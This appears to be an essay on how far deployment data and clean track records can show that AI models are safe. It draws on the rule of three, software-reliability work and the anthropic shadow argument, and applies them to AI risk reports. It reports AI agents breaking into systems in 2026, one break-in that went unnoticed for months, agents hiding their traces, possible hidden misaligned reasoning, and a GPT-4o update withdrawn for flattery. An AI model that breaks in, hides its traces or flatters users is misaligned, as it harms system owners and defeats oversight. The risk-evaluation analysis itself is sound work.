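Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour in real conversations often varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. Changes in what users ask for and adjustments OpenAI makes after release may each explain part of this. So a fall in that rate is not enough to show that a new model is better. Giving both models the same conversations removes the effect of changes in what users ask for.

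The method is unlikely to detect very rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing an example. Old conversations also contain few situations that only a more capable model would get into. Long tasks with tools are difficult to simulate too, because the new model can't be allowed to act on real systems. OpenAI's researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, and with enough background information the imitations became almost impossible to tell from real ones. These simulations would not necessarily have caught the incidents at Anthropic, which arose from a configuration error in a security exercise and not from users' conversations.

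Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average when checked against real use. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

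They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had Petri results, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, whereas Petri tests for serious misbehaviour under pressure. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary conversations also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest instead that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality, such as making fewer things up. In that case, a falling violation rate on Petri would be weaker evidence about serious misbehaviour than it appears to be.

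Simulated deployment could help to measure the release filter, though it doesn't remove it. A developer could run every candidate on the same conversations and publish all the results, including those for candidates it dropped. If the average candidate improved as much as the released models did, a stricter filter could not be the explanation. At present, forecasts can be checked against real use only for models that the developer released. A developer that always releases the candidate with the lowest forecast should also expect the real rate to be somewhat higher than forecast, because of the winner's curse, and the check after release would reveal this.

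Someone outside the company would have to confirm that the list of candidates was complete. For its investigation of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the incident period. An evaluator with similar access during development could record each candidate's violation rate before the company decided which to release.

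## What does a record without disaster show?

Even a million simulated conversations may not include one very rare disaster, so people also argue from experience. They point out that a system has run for years, or that a company has released many models, and nothing terrible has happened. But both the systems still in use and the people judging them are survivors. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many trials the record covers and on what a failure would have done to the record.

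### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose a lift breaks down on each trip with probability *p*, independently of other trips. The chance of *n* trips without a breakdown is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. If the lift has made 1,000 trips without a breakdown, its breakdown rate is unlikely to be above 0.3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to calculate that a kind of AI misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

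The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. A best guess also needs a prior distribution. If every breakdown rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after *n* perfect trips is

1/(*n* + 2).

The estimated chance that the lift breaks down on its next trip starts at 50 per cent, and falls to 8.3 per cent after ten trips without a breakdown and about 1 per cent after a hundred. A lift with a high breakdown rate would probably have broken down by now, so high rates count for less in the estimate as the trips add up, much as fragile lamps disappear from a street. If the possible breakdown rates follow a gamma distribution, the estimate has the same formula as the average frailty of the surviving lamps. Unlike the lamps, though, most of the possible lifts in this calculation never existed, so the estimate falls because we know more about the one real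 lift, which has not changed.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a perfect test record can prove about software that lives depend on. An often quoted requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

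They assumed that the software has a constant but unknown hazard. For someone who starts with no opinion about the hazard and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is 50 per cent, and the chance that it will run for another 9,000 is only 10 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a further billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years for one copy or 114 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

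Someone with good reason to trust the software before testing can claim more, but nearly all of the claim comes from that prior belief. In a simple version of the model, each hour of testing without a failure adds one hour to the median time to failure. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and ends up with a median of a million hours must have started with a median of 999,000.

A company's good track record also helps less than one might expect. Suppose all five products it has made with the same method turned out to be extremely reliable. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected chance of success for the next product after *n* successes in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five, that is 6/7, which leaves one chance in seven that the next product will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a track record with a long test gives more confidence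 than either alone, but not dramatically more.

Some systems are very reliable, and heavy use of many copies can demonstrate it. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But people get this evidence only after they have come to depend on the system.

The certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical failure rate, because no available method could confirm one, and recommended good practice instead. British guidelines for nuclear power did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that required a lower risk needed other protection as well. By the rule of three, about 30,000 test demands without a failure would support the more modest claim of one failure in 10,000. According to *Software Reliability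 and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by testing.

### When the system or its use changes

All these calculations assume that the next trial is like the earlier ones. Suppose a program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, which gives an estimated rate of one failure per 10,000 hours. An engineer then changes the program, with a 1 per cent chance of adding a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours on average. The estimated failure rate doubles, because a 1 per cent chance of one failure per 100 hours adds one expected failure per 10,000 hours. The old record is no evidence about the new fault, and only further running without failures can rule it out.

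Most changes to a program are meant to improve it, and many do. In test data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th repair and the 130th. This gain of less than fourfold required an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The remaining faults are rarer through selection by survival, but the program itself has really improved. That improvement can stop once a repair is as likely to add a fault as to remove one.

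A good record can become a poor guide to reliability when a system is put to a new use, just as it can when the design changes. The same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for a different one. Similarly, Sheahan and Carroll got poor forecasts for tasks with tools when they used conversations from 2023 and 2024.

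### Failures missing from the record

A record can also be clean because the failures have dropped out of it. Suppose companies put 1,000 devices into service, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing in its first year, and regulators withdraw every device that fails. After a year about 500 devices remain, all with perfect records. If the chance of failure had been 1 per cent, about 990 would remain, also with perfect records. An inspector who looks only at the records of devices in service can't distinguish the two cases, but could if they knew how many devices had been withdrawn.

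AI systems get withdrawn too. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. A survey of the models in service a month later would not have included that version.

The rule of three doesn't work for the inspector, who is looking at these devices because they haven't failed. If the inspector instead picks one device at the start of the year and it lasts the year, that is some evidence of safety, since a low-risk device is about twice as likely to last as a high-risk one.

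Failures can also go unnoticed. If people notice each failure with probability *d*, then *n* trials with no known failure only make failure rates above about 3/(*nd*) unlikely. If they notice one failure in ten, this limit is ten times as high as if they noticed every failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. The search had missed another set of transcripts, and a fourth break-in, from January, was discovered only in August, after staff had begun gathering material for METR.

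### When a failure would remove the observer

Some disasters would leave nobody alive to study the record, so nobody can observe a record that includes one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of events such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which occurs with probability *P*. If it occurs, humanity survives with probability *Q*. In their example, *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the catastrophe and 50 of those still end up with observers. The other 500 planets have a quiet history. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50 have the catastrophe in their past, or

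*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 9.1 per cent.

Observers who took this share as the chance of a catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. If nobody survives a catastrophe, every observer sees a clean record, whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the chance of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

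The "shadow" in the title is the part of the past in which we could not find certain events, because we would not exist if they had happened. For example, no geologist could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit Earth in the last million years. Older or smaller impacts are compatible with our existence, so the effect is strongest for large and recent ones.

Other records can help, such as the Moon's craters, because the impacts there didn't threaten anyone on Earth. But scientists couldn't date enough of these craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago. Telescope searches for nearby asteroids are more useful because they measure the source of the danger directly.

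### Is survival itself evidence?

Later critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that the shadow creates a bias. Their central objection is that survival is itself evidence about the risk, and that anyone who takes it into account needs no further correction.

A climber has to cross a snow bridge five times. The bridge is equally likely to be sound, with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, or rotten, with a 50 per cent chance. A sound bridge holds for all five crossings with probability 0.951, and a rotten one with probability 0.031. A friend who watches it hold all five times from the edge should therefore be 97 per cent sure that it is sound. The climber could not have survived a collapse to report it, but has seen the same five crossings as the friend, and it would be strange if the two had to disagree.

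The same reasoning applies to the planets. The chance that a planet has a quiet history *and* has observers is 1 − *P*, which doesn't depend on *Q*. So a clean record should lower our estimate of *P* by the same amount whether the catastrophe is deadly or harmless.

Ćirković and colleagues' more general model leads to the same result. It has *N* periods, in each of which a disaster occurs with probability α and is lethal with probability β. The chance of surviving with *k* disasters in the past is

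[number of ways to choose *k* periods out of *N*] × α^*k* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *k*) × (1 − β)^*k*.

The factors containing α are the same as if no disaster were ever lethal. Under the paper's starting assumption that all values of α and β are equally likely, the expected value of α is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), whatever β is. With no disasters, it is 1/(*N* + 2), as in the lift example.

Survivors on dangerous planets do underestimate their risk. Suppose that 1,000 planets each have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that nobody would survive, and another 1,000 each have a 50 per cent chance. Survivors will then live on about 990 of the safer planets and 500 of the dangerous ones. If they all say there is a 66 per cent chance that their planet is one of the safer ones, those on the dangerous planets are too optimistic, but the figure is right for survivors as a whole, because 66 per cent of the inhabited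 planets are safer ones. This is the reverse of the optimizer's curse, because the estimate is wrong on average for a given true risk but right on average for people who see a given record.

Whether we can count our own survival in this way depends on how observers should reason, which is disputed. Suppose all planets in the universe share the same unknown risk, and there are so many planets that some will have observers whether the risk is low or high. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, I should reason as if I were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. If catastrophes always kill, every one of those observers has a clean record, so the record is no evidence and the odds between a safe universe and a dangerous one stay even. Under the *self-indication assumption*, I should also favour universes with more observers. After five periods, 951 of every 1,000 planets in the safe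 universe can still have observers, compared with 31 in the dangerous one, so the odds are the same as the climber's. The drawback of this second assumption is that I should also favour any theory on which the universe is extremely crowded, merely because I exist.

The shadow argument therefore works for people who have a reason not to count survival as evidence. They might have such a reason for dangers older than any observer, such as asteroid impacts, and in that case telescopes are a better guide than history. The same goes for the anthropic reading of Earth's long habitability. The argument is much weaker for a danger that arose when people already existed, such as nuclear weapons, because we are in the climber's position. People in 1945 could have decided what to conclude if humanity still existed in 2026.

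By the rule of three, 81 years without a nuclear war that ended humanity show only that an annual risk above about 4 per cent is unlikely. The same would be true for a historian watching from another planet. For new dangers, the shortage of evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini found with software, is a bigger problem than the observer's position.

### What near misses add

Near misses provide information that a clean record can't. In the model with *N* periods, each disaster that people survive raises the estimate of how often disasters happen and lowers the estimate of how often they are lethal. If *k* of them have occurred, the expected value of β is 1/(*k* + 2). These are the results for four periods:

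| Disasters survived | Chance of a disaster next period | Chance that it is lethal | Chance of a lethal disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | 13.9% |

Near misses raise the estimated overall risk, but they can't quite double it, because each one is also evidence that disasters are survivable. This limit depends on people not knowing at the start how lethal the disasters are. If they already knew, four near misses in four periods would make the estimated risk five times as high as no near misses would.

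In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) draw some reassurance from the AI break-ins of 2026 because the misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They take this as support for their "continuity hypothesis". The incidents do show that warnings can come before a catastrophe. But agents that were good at hiding their traces would be less likely to appear in the record, so known incidents are a poor guide to how well agents can hide. The chance that an incident is catastrophic may also rise as agents become more capable, whereas β is fixed in the model.

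### Anthropic's risk ratings

Published assessments of AI risk rely partly on experience. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR thought some of the report's conclusions might be overconfident, in particular because Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the tests had not revealed. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

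In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. The higher rating may not mean that any model became more dangerous. The January break-in went undetected at first, and learning of it later can raise an estimate of risk, just as a year without known incidents can lower one.

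Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is another argument from a good track record. If there had been ten earlier models and none had the problem, the formula for successive products would give a one in 12 chance that the next one has it. The real evidence could be stronger, because Anthropic also tests each model directly. It could also be weaker, because successive models are not independent draws from an unchanging process, and the record would not include misalignment that nobody noticed. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

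METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the new rating. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the reviewers questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

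METR's earlier verdict on Opus 4 rested partly on that model's limited capabilities. If the risk is low because models are weak, the absence of a catastrophe so far is hardly any evidence that they are aligned. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whether its aims are good or bad, just as the devices still in service would have had the same record whether the failure rate was high or low. Less severe misbehaviour is more informative, because weak models are already capable of it.

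The limits on capability may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate danger, AI that automates AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Once developers put much more capable models into use, the years without disaster under weaker models will be little evidence that the new ones are safe, just as the hours a program ran without failure before a major change are little evidence that the changed program is reliable.
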